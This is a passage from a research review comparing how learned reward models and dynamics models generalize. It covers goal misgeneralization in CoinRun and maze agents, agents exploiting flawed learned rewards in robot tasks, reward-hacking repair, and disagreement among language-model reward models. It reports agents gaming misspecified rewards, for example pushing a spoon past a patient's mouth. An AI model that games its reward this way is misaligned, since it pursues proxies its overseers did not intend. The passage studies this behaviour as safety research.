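Timor and colleagues' experiment shows that a directly labeled reward can be easier to learn than the dynamics. It can't show which of the two generalizes further, because the held-out steps came from the same distribution as the training steps. The reward was also an arbitrary function of a fully visible state, with no noise or human judgment. Testing whether indirect observation causes rewards to generalize badly would require varying how the learner observes rewards and then changing the environment.

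Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) come closest to this comparison in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They used a simulated maze in which the agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned reward functions from step-by-step labels, from comparisons between five-step trajectories, and from an expert's behavior. To learn from the expert's behavior, they used two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They then trained new agents on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and measured the true return. A higher (less negative) return is better.

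| Reward used to train the agent | Original maze | Wall moved |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from step labels | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned from behavior, using states only | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from behavior, using states and actions | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The rewards learned from step labels and from comparisons worked in both mazes. After the wall moved, they gave slightly better results than the true reward, probably because of noise in training. That the comparisons worked fits the theorem of Skalse and colleagues that noisy comparisons of fragments can be as informative as labels.

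The rewards learned from behavior failed even in the original maze, so the moved wall can't be the reason. Reward ambiguity might be, but the methods' training data differed too much to tell. The two successful methods used millions of labeled steps from a wide range of behavior, while the expert's demonstrations covered 100,000 steps. Gleave and colleagues also found that learning from behavior was less stable. They did not test a reward learned only from complete returns, and they trained their agents in the real simulator, without a learned dynamics model.

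*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) provides a smaller piece of evidence. Its reward models trained directly on the true reward showed little potential shaping, as the theorems would predict when labels are direct. The paper attributes this partly to the environment and learning method, and cautions that learned rewards can contain a lot of shaping in general.

Timor and colleagues' environment would suit the missing experiment because researchers can replace its dynamics network and keep its reward network. They would train half of the reward models on a reward label for every step and half on the return of each episode, then test all of them under both the original dynamics and new ones. The results so far suggest these outcomes.

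| Reward labels | Dynamics after training | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | Unchanged | Good plans |
| Every step | Changed | Good plans in states that training covered |
| Returns only | Unchanged | Good plans, even if the step rewards are wrong |
| Returns only | Changed | Possibly bad plans, as in the two-move example |

For a fair comparison, the learner that sees only returns should get as many returns as the other learner gets step labels. Otherwise, having fewer labels could explain its failures. Episodes in this environment last 500 steps, so 200,000 returns would take 100 million steps. The planner should also receive the new dynamics, so that the comparison tests only the reward model. To compare how well the two models generalize, one would keep the rules the same and start the agent in states outside the training range.

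The dynamics student should also predict only one number, such as a single coordinate of the next state, without a tanh that would put it at a disadvantage. Dividing each error by the variance of its target would remove the difference in units. Learning the dynamics and learning the reward would then be the same mathematical problem of predicting one number from a state and an action, so any remaining difference would have to come from the shapes of the two functions. Another group of students could learn the same coordinate from only its sum over each episode. If they failed in the same way as the reward models trained on returns, the cause would be the summing, not anything special about rewards.

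The outcome in the last row of the table is hard to predict. As in the two-move example, a reward model that takes just the state and action as input can include potential shaping only by encoding part of the old dynamics. A small network may be unable to do that, or may fit the true reward more easily. Its inductive bias could then lead it to the true reward, even though the returns don't rule out shaped ones.

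## Experiments on dynamics models outside their training data

A reward model trained on returns relies on its inductive bias to get the individual rewards right. A dynamics model also relies on its inductive bias when the agent reaches a state or tries an action missing from the training data. Dynamics models may generalize better, because observing one physical event helps predict others. Seeing a plate fall in the kitchen shows roughly how a cup would fall in the hall, but knowing the reward for storing clean plates doesn't help much in predicting the reward for feeding the cat.

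### Why one transition constrains another

Whether observed transitions determine an unobserved one depends on which transition rules the learner considers possible. *Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026) gives an exact condition for deterministic worlds. The observations identify the result of action a in state s if and only if every possible rule T that agrees with all of them gives the same T(s, a).

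Suppose an agent has four actions on a 10-by-10 grid whose edges wrap around, so the dynamics are a table with 400 entries. If any table is possible, observing 399 entries does not constrain the last one, because every value for it is consistent with the others. The same is true of a table of 400 rewards.

If each action moves the agent the same distance in the same direction from every cell, then four observations, one per action, determine all 400 entries. Only this assumption makes so few observations sufficient, and a similar assumption would do the same for rewards. If the reward depends only on which of five colors the agent's next cell has, then five observations, one per color, determine every reward for a learner that can see the colors and knows where each move leads.

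In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of dynamics model on 10,000 transitions from two simple simulated worlds to measure how badly models can do without a suitable assumption. A lookup table predicted every test transition correctly when the quantities stayed in the training range, and none when they were ten times larger. A small neural network predicted 70 percent correctly in the training range and none at the larger scale.

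They then gave a language model 1,000 transitions from one of these worlds, which simulates a software team's backlog, bugs and "debt" (shortcuts in the code that cause trouble later), and asked it to write programs that reproduced them. The programs got 43 percent of the test transitions right both within the training range and beyond it. A neural network trained on the same data got 40 percent right within the range and none beyond it. The programs' advantage was mostly outside the training range, since a program that adds and divides applies the same operations to large numbers as to small ones.

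### Whether rewards follow comparable laws

An inductive bias helps only if it suits the function being learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) motivates its experiments with the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning method beats any other on average over all possible functions. If dynamics are easier to learn than rewards, it must be because the assumptions that make learning easy are true of the physical world more often than comparable assumptions are true of rewards.

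The physical world fits such assumptions very well. Objects affect what is near them, energy is conserved, and water behaves the same way in every kitchen. An agent that has never washed a cracked plate can use what it has learned about water, soap and pottery in other tasks. But the rewards for whole plates don't determine whether a cracked one should go in the cabinet or the bin, and two users might disagree about it. The learner could use a user's other choices as a guide, but only as far as that user is consistent.

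On the other hand, a task's reward can be much simpler than the world in which the task takes place. Researchers often assume that a reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, and for a game's score this can be exactly right. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a condition under which similar simplicity helps a dynamics model. The condition is that each variable in the next state depends on only a few of the current variables, and that training has covered the relevant combinations of them. A model that has learned the right dependences can then predict the results of new situations without extrapolating. For example, whether a plate comes out clean may depend on the soap and the water but not on what is in the cabinet, so rearranging the cabinet doesn't affect the prediction.

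The same condition applies to rewards and may be easier to satisfy there, because a reward model has only one output. So it is doubtful that dynamics are simpler than rewards. The better argument for dynamics is that the same physical laws apply in every task, so data from any task can help a learner find them.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

Shared laws help only if the model has learned them. Nam and colleagues tested this on four standard simulated tasks. In one of them, Push-T, the agent pushes a block into a target position. The training data come from expert runs and include the observation that follows each action. When the expert is far from the block, it usually moves straight toward the block. A model can therefore make good predictions by assuming that the agent always does so, whatever action the model is given. As in the linear example where the agent always chose a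 = z, the data do not separate the effect of the action from that of the state.

Nam and colleagues then changed the goals while keeping the physics the same. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent has to go around the block without touching it. They built eight variants like this and checked that each variable stayed within the range covered in training, so only the combinations of values were rare or new.

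Models that learn from camera images failed on many of the new goals, including Avoid-T. To test whether the images were the problem, Nam and colleagues also trained three models directly on the true state. Planning with these models worked as well as before, or better, when the agent only had to move through free space. When it had to push or grasp objects, planning got worse, and prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

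This pattern makes sense because a step to the left has much the same effect anywhere in an empty room, while the effect of a push depends on exactly where the hand touches the block. A model can reuse what it learned about steps, but it can predict pushes only if it has learned how position, shape and action interact.

Nam and colleagues also kept the state fixed and swapped in different actions to see how much the predictions changed. The predictions changed least where the goal most constrained the expert's behavior, which suggests that the models were partly ignoring the action. The training data lacked different actions in the same states. Every step had a label, so sparse supervision cannot explain these failures.

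*Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (Obelisk Team, 2025) measured how much a learned model's errors affect an agent's decisions. The agent is in a grid world with zombies that harm it, "angels" that destroy zombies, and single-use blocks that can destroy a zombie or break down a door. Training included each of these three elements and every pair, but never all three together. In the test, several zombies surround the agent, the angels are shut in a room, and there is one block. The best plan is to use the block to let the angels out.

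Before acting, the agent runs three simulated trials in its learned world model. When the researchers replaced this model with the true simulator but kept the same agent, the share of test episodes in which it opened the right door rose to about 85 percent. The learned model must therefore have caused many of the agent's mistakes. A further test traced most of the problem to the part of the model that predicts what happens next, not the part that compresses observations.

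The agent had trained with the true simulator and used the learned model only at test time, so some of its mistakes may come from that switch instead of the new combination. The learned model also predicts rewards, using the same compressed code it uses to predict observations. Replacing it corrects both kinds of prediction, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from better dynamics.

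### Orbits without Newton's laws

A model can predict planetary motion accurately without learning the underlying law. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It learned to predict each position from the earlier ones. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variance.

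If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, a little extra training should have been enough for it to output the gravitational force on a planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The masses of the planet and the sun are m₁ and m₂, and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues gave it this extra training and then used a program to search for a formula that matched its outputs. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they gave a model the true masses, velocities and positions instead, the same procedure found the correct law every time.

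Part of this test is unfair. A light planet's orbit depends on the sun's mass but hardly at all on the planet's own mass. Orbits therefore reveal a planet's acceleration but not its mass, and the force is the product of the two. More orbits of the same kind would not resolve this ambiguity in the dynamics. But orbits do show how acceleration changes with distance, and three of the five formulas do not contain distance.

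Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained a network to predict moves, then trained it further to output the position of every piece. The board it output was often wrong but still had the same legal next moves as the real one. The network had apparently kept the information about the board that it needed to predict moves and lost some of the rest.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. The network had to learn from data which symbols stood for neighboring positions, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a simpler set of orbits, all around the same sun, and gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the inputs during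 training, which kept small errors from building up.

With these changes, the networks predicted well but did not learn Newton's law. A network that saw up to 100 past positions seemed to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue it, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton. Under Newton's law, the next position after a short time step depends only on the last two. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions, it switched to something closer to Newton's law. The table shows how much of the variance in each quantity they could recover from the networks' internal activity.

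| Positions the network sees | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 90% | About 99.8% |
| 2 | About 99.9% | About 90% |

The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, so anyone choosing between the two networks by their accuracy on orbits would have picked it. With a second sun, planets would no longer follow ellipses, and the two methods would make different predictions. Liu and colleagues expect networks that use forces to generalize further, but they did not test this. Their experiment does show that a small change in inductive bias can change which of two rules a network learns when both fit the data.

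### Physical laws in video models

Video generators also receive dense supervision, since every frame is a label for the frames before it. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested them on simulated two-dimensional scenes in which objects move and collide according to exact laws. The test scenes included familiar situations, new combinations, and situations outside the training range. The generators tended to imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Color mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, velocity and shape, even though velocity is essential to mechanics and color is irrelevant. The researchers conclude that larger models and datasets are not enough for video generators to discover physical laws.

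In a more recent and more successful experiment, *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained six existing video generators on 5,206 videos of lamps hanging from a shaking ceiling. The shaking came from 91 earthquake records and models of 15 buildings. Before this training, none of the generators could produce a normal swing. The training objective included no physics terms.

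Li and colleagues then tested whether six generators reproduced three features of a real pendulum. It swings most when the ceiling shakes at the pendulum's natural frequency, it moves along a circular arc, and a large swing takes longer than a small one. A 60-degree swing takes only 7.1 percent longer than a 10-degree swing, and this effect accounted for only 0.74 percent of the squared motion in the training videos. All six generators reproduced the first feature and five reproduced all three, provided they were first given two seconds of motion.

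Li and colleagues also tested the generators on changes that never occurred in the training records. They halved, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through a video. The best generator followed 60 of the 63 changes accurately, and the worst followed 27.

Some failures occurred because the model misinterpreted the scene, not because it hadn't learned the law. Given a single image of a lamp held at 60 degrees, one generator left the lamp hanging in midair. When given two seconds of a real swing that ended in the same position, it continued the swing correctly. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) similarly reports that the internal states of video generators contain information about whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the generated video breaks the laws of physics.

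The two main results are compatible. The lamps all obeyed one equation and were seen from one fixed camera, but they were shaken in many different ways. That variety probably helped the generators as varied actions help an agent, by showing how the same lamp responds to different pushes. The test cases were also fairly close to the training cases. For example, the training pendulums were 0.81 to 1.51 meters long, and the test extended the range to 0.70 to 1.76 meters.

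Building a physical law into a model can greatly reduce the data it needs. *Learning Neural Constitutive Laws From Motion Observations for Generalizable PDE Dynamics* (2023) builds the general equation of motion into a simulator, so that a neural network only has to learn how a particular material responds to deformation. After training on a single motion of 1,000 particles, the simulator produced realistic results for new speeds, new shapes and a sloping surface, while a network without the equation did not. Less specific assumptions can help too. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) found that a model that represents scenes in 3D could handle edited scenes and greater drop heights, while a model that works on 2D images seemed to rely on memorized patterns.

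### Learning new rules from a few transitions

A bias toward ordinary physics makes predictions worse when the rules are unusual. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026) first shows models a video of objects that follow an uncommon rule. The models then see half a second of new motion, before any collision, and must predict the next five seconds. That half second looks the same under the uncommon rule and the usual one, so only the first video can reveal which applies. The models still tended to follow the usual rule.

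Training a model on many different sets of rules can make it better at using evidence about new ones. In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a grid world with hidden rules that change what the agent's commands do, for instance by rotating their directions. They trained a model in worlds with one such rule each and tested it in worlds with two. During testing, they kept the model's weights fixed and gave it example transitions from random actions in the new world. The model predicted the next state correctly 31.6 percent of the time without examples and 69.3 percent of the time with 256 examples.

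In separate runs, Yan and colleagues altered the examples to find out what the model was using. They also measured how often an agent planning with the model reached its goal.

| Examples from the new world | Correct predictions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| 256 with the right rules | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| 256 with the right rules, from a different map | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| 256 with the wrong rules, from the same map | 22.0% | 2.4% |
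| 256 with the actions reassigned among them | 40.2% | 7.4% |
| One example repeated | 36.8% | 8.2% |

Using a different map made almost no difference, while reassigning the actions removed most of the benefit, so the model was evidently using the link between actions and results. The repeated example is especially relevant to supervision density because it provides many labels, but those after the first add no new information.

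However, when a new rule made a gate block horizontal movement, the model often wrongly predicted that the agent would pass through. In the grid world, the models with the largest training budgets had lower errors on the rules they trained on but, by one measure, higher errors on unseen pairs of those rules. Yan and colleagues call this rise in errors "compositional overfitting", meaning that further training on single rules can make a model worse at predicting their combined effects. The benefit of examples for reaching goals also fell with more training, from a peak of 45.9 percentage points to 26.6.

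Random examples may also miss the transitions that matter most. Schwoebel and colleagues suspected that this was why their language model's programs got only 43 percent of transitions right, since a larger model did no better. In the software world, the number of bugs grows by the amount of debt divided by a number k, rounded down. Whether k is 4 or 5, the formula predicts no new bugs while the debt is below 4. Random actions rarely let the debt grow large enough to tell such values apart.

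Schwoebel and colleagues listed 108 possible rules and had a program eliminate each one after its first wrong prediction. One version of the program acted at random. The other chose the action on which the remaining rules disagreed most, building up debt when there was a tie. Over five hidden rules, the version that chose its actions needed an average of 11.2 transitions to find the right one. The random version needed 14.7, and it never identified two of the five within its budget. For those two rules, progress stopped while several candidates remained, so collecting more transitions in the same way was not helping.

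The correct rule was among the candidates from the start, which made the task much easier than most scientific problems. *ALDER* (2026) relaxes this assumption with a system that can revise its candidate equations as well as choose experiments for which they predict different results. Amin and Singh used the same principle to infer rewards by letting an experimenter choose the environments in which an agent acts, so well-chosen observations are useful beyond learning dynamics.

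### Dense labels and new situations

Dense supervision alone did not make dynamics models generalize. The models that failed in *AnyGoal*, on planetary forces and in Kang and colleagues' videos had a label for every step or frame. Models generalized better when the training data showed the same situation under different actions or rules, when the learner could choose informative transitions, or when the model's design matched the structure of the world. These could also help reward models, but none of these experiments tested whether a reward model given the same help would generalize less far.

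In practice, though, a dynamics model has an advantage after training ends. An agent sees the results of its actions wherever it goes, so it keeps collecting the kind of examples that Yan and colleagues supplied, but it usually gets new reward labels only if someone provides them. Its knowledge of the world could therefore adapt to new environments better than its goals do. This advantage would come from a difference in data and would disappear if the agent also received a reward label for every new step.

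## Experiments on learned rewards that fit the training data and fail elsewhere

Dynamics models with a label for every step often failed outside their training data, so similar failures in reward models would prove little. Too few labels, or training data that omit the relevant situations, would harm both kinds of model. A reward model's failure supports the residual asymmetry between reward and dynamics only if it would persist with plentiful labels and full coverage.

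### Accurate rewards that mislead an agent

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on comparisons between trajectories in simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on the patient's arm. A program labeled every comparison without error using the task's known true reward. The trajectories came from an expert policy with varying amounts of randomness, from none to completely random actions.

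The researchers then trained new agents to maximize the learned rewards. The table shows how often these agents succeeded.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

With the most data, the reward models judged between 93 and 98 percent of new comparisons correctly, so they would have passed an ordinary test. Yet in all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failed agent a higher return than it gave an agent trained on the true reward. The learned rewards were therefore wrong, and poor reinforcement learning alone does not explain the low success rates.

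In the training trajectories for Feeding, the spoon nearly always approached the patient from the front, so moving it closer to the mouth also moved it toward the back of the patient's head. The reward model learned to reward this backward movement, and the agent therefore pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun. Faster arms had slightly higher true rewards in the training data, and the agent reached speeds far beyond any in that data. Removing inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the results in Reacher.

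Missing coverage explains these failures better than the ambiguity described by the theorems, since the agents failed by going where the training trajectories rarely or never went. The ambiguity is unlikely to be the main reason, because potential shaping is harmless while the dynamics stay the same, as they did here.

More data helped in Feeding but hardly at all in the other two tasks. The 67-fold increase in comparisons came from only 8 times as many trajectories (324 instead of 40), because Tien and colleagues compared every pair, and all the trajectories came from the same kind of noisy expert. Random actions would eventually take the spoon behind the patient's head often enough to correct the reward model, so in principle this is still estimation error, but correcting it could take an enormous number of trajectories.

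The reward was easier to learn for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, because its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. The reward learned from 780 comparisons again favored a bad policy over a good one, but the reward learned from 52,326 correctly gave the good policy a much higher return. Itch Scratching is harder because its true reward depends jointly on contact, force and movement since the last contact. The reward model received all of this information as input but failed to combine it correctly. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that showed directly whether the robot had just scratched the right spot.

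In another test of Feeding, the reward model's inputs left out the food. The agent brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the reward model had all the relevant inputs. No number of comparisons could let a reward model distinguish a full spoon from an empty one if its inputs were the same for both. This ambiguity remains with equal reward and dynamics data, but hidden information limits dynamics models too, as in the jet engine where dirt masked the wear.

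Mistakes in the labels made the results worse, although in theory noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than error-free ones. In one test, fewer than 3 percent of the labels were wrong, yet adding comparisons seemed to make the agent perform worse. The theorems assume unlimited data and a learner that can represent the true reward, and neither assumption can be relied on in these experiments.

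Missing coverage is a weaker explanation for another result from Tien and colleagues, who also let the reward model learn from the agent's own behavior. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 trajectories from the latest agent, compared them with one another and with the original ones, and continued training both the reward model and the agent. The agent still performed poorly. The comparisons covered the states the agent had started to visit, but they included few new trajectories, and each gave a single label for two whole trajectories. A label for every step might have corrected the reward faster.

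### Direct labels from a narrow range of behavior

Direct reward labels are not enough if they cover only steps taken by an expert. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained reward models on the true reward for each step an expert took, so the labels were as dense and direct as those for a dynamics model usually are. One environment was a grid in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise.

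The reward model still did not learn the true rule. Adding a second goal block distorted its outputs, although an agent trained on them happened to do well. The paper predicts a much worse failure in an environment with an object that destroys the goal. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and get a true return of 0.

Gleave and colleagues also trained a reward model on step labels, but from a much wider range of behavior, and it still worked after they moved a wall. This suggests that narrow coverage is the problem, though the environments differed too. Expert data caused similar trouble for the dynamics models in *AnyGoal*.

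### Rewards that fail to train a second agent

Researchers often train a reward model and an agent together, then judge the reward by how well that agent performs. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the finished reward could also train a new agent from scratch. Retraining sometimes failed in both small tabular environments and simulated robot control. How badly it failed depended on the reward model's design and the trajectories used to train the reward model.

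Missing coverage probably explains much of why learned rewards fail outside their training data. When a reward model and an agent learn together, people correct the reward mainly for things that agent does. Suppose an agent learning to clean a kitchen never hides dirty plates under the sink. Nobody labels that behavior, so the reward model could score it highly without anyone noticing. A second agent trained on the same reward model, but with different random starting weights, might try it early in training.

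*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a flawed reward function and uses human preferences to learn a correction to it. The repaired rewards mostly succeeded in training new agents with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). In a simulation of pandemic policy, training the new agent for longer improved the results. But the length of training mattered in general, and the paper recommends training a new agent for as many steps as the repair used. Longer training may lead to behavior that nobody checked during the repair.

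### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong goal while receiving the correct reward at every step. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known example, which uses a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts on the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 at every other step. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

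This agent had no reward model, so the experiment concerns its effective objective. Every step had a correct reward label, so indirect labels can't have caused the failure. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the end" earn exactly the same rewards, so adding more such levels could not distinguish them.

An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so it is easy to misjudge the size of the failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59 percent of 50,000 test levels where the coin was no longer at the end. That was only 3.6 percentage points above the baseline, and the paper suggests that the difference may have come from the agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

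Langosco and colleagues tested the role of coverage by placing the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing so in 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The agent received a reward for every step in all of these runs, so the difference was in coverage. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20 percent of the level learned to find them anywhere. Training apparently has to include enough cases where the coin is away from the end of the level, but it doesn't have to include every possible coin position.

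A dynamics model trained on the original levels would have a similar problem. The episode ends when the agent reaches the coin, but the coin is always right beside the wall, so the data don't show which of the two ends the episode. If the coin were in the middle of the level, the model could wrongly predict that the game continues after the agent touches it. The same change to the training levels would correct both mistakes.

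The agent's "critic", which estimates the future return, and its "actor", which chooses the actions, learned different wrong rules from the same experience. The critic gave its highest estimates at the wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor kept moving right and went through in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

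### When informative levels are rare

A few training levels that distinguish the intended goal from an alternative are not always enough for an agent to learn the intended one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find cheese in mazes. In most training levels the cheese was in the top left corner, so going to the corner worked as well as going to the cheese. In a small share of levels, which the researchers call "distinguishing" levels, the cheese was somewhere else, so only going to the cheese worked.

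With ordinary training, agents kept going to the corner until about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing. The threshold was similar in a task with keys and chests, where the wrong goal is to collect more keys than needed. In a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 percent distinguishing levels was enough to prevent agents from learning to seek the dish instead.

Rare levels have little effect on training because they contribute little to the average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1 percent of levels are distinguishing. An agent that ignores the cheese completely then loses at most 0.01 from its average return. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, the agent can be left with the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this reasoning to prove only that such an outcome is possible. Whether it happens depends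 on the learner's inductive bias.

The data in these experiments ruled out the wrong goal, because even 1 percent of a long training run contains many levels that distinguish it from the intended one. The failure therefore came from a shortage of informative examples, like the shortage of nonzero rewards that kept DreamerV3 from learning some tasks.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, explain how a learner might move from the wrong goal to the right one. They analyze an idealized learner that, after n episodes, favors the policy with the lowest value of

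n × regret + λ log n.

Regret is how far a policy's average return falls short of the best possible one. λ measures the policy's complexity, and is lower when more settings of the network's weights near the policy work almost equally well. The regret term grows faster with the amount of data than the complexity term, so the learner starts with simple policies and switches to better ones once it has enough data for their lower regret to outweigh their added complexity.

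For example, suppose "go to the corner" has a λ that is lower by 10 than that of "go to the cheese", and a regret that is higher by 0.1. In this model, the learner switches to "go to the cheese" when n / log n = 10 / 0.1 = 100, which is after about 650 episodes. If distinguishing levels are ten times rarer, the difference in regret falls to 0.01 and the switch takes about 9,100 episodes. If there are no such levels, the difference is zero and the learner never switches.

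Elliott and colleagues saw stages like these in a simplified version of the cheese task without inner walls. In one run, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agent first moved up or left at random. It then headed for the top left, passing through the cheese when it was on the way, and only later went straight to the cheese. Estimated complexity rose at each transition as regret fell. The link between the idealized learner and ordinary training is still unproved, and the experiments cover one small environment.

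### Choosing the levels that matter

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training works better when an algorithm selects levels where the agent's regret is high. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the algorithm selects more levels with the cheese away from the corner. The researchers prove that an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level.

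In the corner task, every regret-based method tested succeeded when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method, which also made small edits to levels and was given the best possible return for each, succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one level in 100,000. It could succeed even with no distinguishing levels at the start if its edits could create some.

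When the best possible return on a level was unknown, the method had to estimate it from the highest return agents had achieved there so far. This made the method worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests. Agents rarely got a high return on the distinguishing levels by chance, so the method underestimated how much better they could do on those levels.

Schwoebel and colleagues used much the same idea to learn dynamics. For goals, though, someone has to supply the correct reward in each new level, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this is possible. Supplying it is easy when the goal is to reach cheese in a simulated maze, but it could be hard in a situation the designers never considered.

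### Which goal an agent learns when several fit

When several goals fit the training data equally well, inductive bias determines which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so color mattered more than shape.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied such choices on a much larger scale. The researchers trained 298 agents to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a different object. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with new colors and shapes, in 100 mazes per pair.

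The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. For each of the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, Brown and Young used some of the agent's choices to score the objects. In 90 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents never had to choose between two rewarding objects in the training mazes. Shape usually mattered more than color, unlike in the experiment with the yellow line, so even a small change in the setup may reverse the bias.

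The researchers also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Each color and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises the values of its color and shape until the total reaches a fixed target. In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another.

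Suppose that all features start at 0 and gain value equally fast, and that the target for the goal object's total value is 4. Training on a red ring gives red and ring a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, the object already has a value of 2 because it is red. Training adds 1 each to red and cross, leaving red at 3, ring at 2 and cross at 1. The agent would now choose a blue ring over a blue cross, even though its latest goal was a cross. As in this example, the real agents kept valuing features of their first goal, and they valued a new feature less when it came with one they already valued.

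The full model uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. When the researchers fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages fairly well. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order seems to matter less than the example suggests. Each agent used only one random seed, and all had the same network design.

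These results make ambiguity look less dangerous in one respect, because a goal that the data don't determine may still be predictable. But predicting the goal required many agents trained in similar ways, and the predicted goal may not be the intended one.

### Twenty-five reward models for language

Researchers can use language models to see how much the choice of goal depends on chance. Developers first pretrain a model on a large amount of general text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples for a particular task, such as predicting which of two responses people prefer.

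Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a model that differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and which sample of the text each copy saw. They fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds on the same data, producing 25 reward models. They repeated this for three tasks and three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

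On held-out data of the same kind, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4 percent on preferences between summaries and 69.2 percent on preferences between an assistant's replies, with standard deviations below one percentage point. They agreed much less on which of several new responses was best. The table shows how often two of the largest models picked the same response.

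| Responses to choose from | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Replies, same pretraining | Replies, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.9% | 78.1% | 86.0% | 81.2% |
| 16 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 54.7% | 43.6% |
| 32 | 49.7% | 32.3% | 46.6% | 34.5% |

Some of the decline is unavoidable, because the best two of 32 responses may be almost equally good. Two models choosing at random would agree 3 percent of the time. The scores show more clearly how much the disagreement matters. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, its picks scored an average of 2.21 higher than a random summary by its own scoring, but only 1.68 higher when scored by models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to the model that made the choice or to its pretraining.

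The reward models disagreed even more when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to maximize one of the rewards. As the language model's summaries moved further from those it wrote before this training, the reward models ranked them less alike, especially if the reward models had been pretrained differently.

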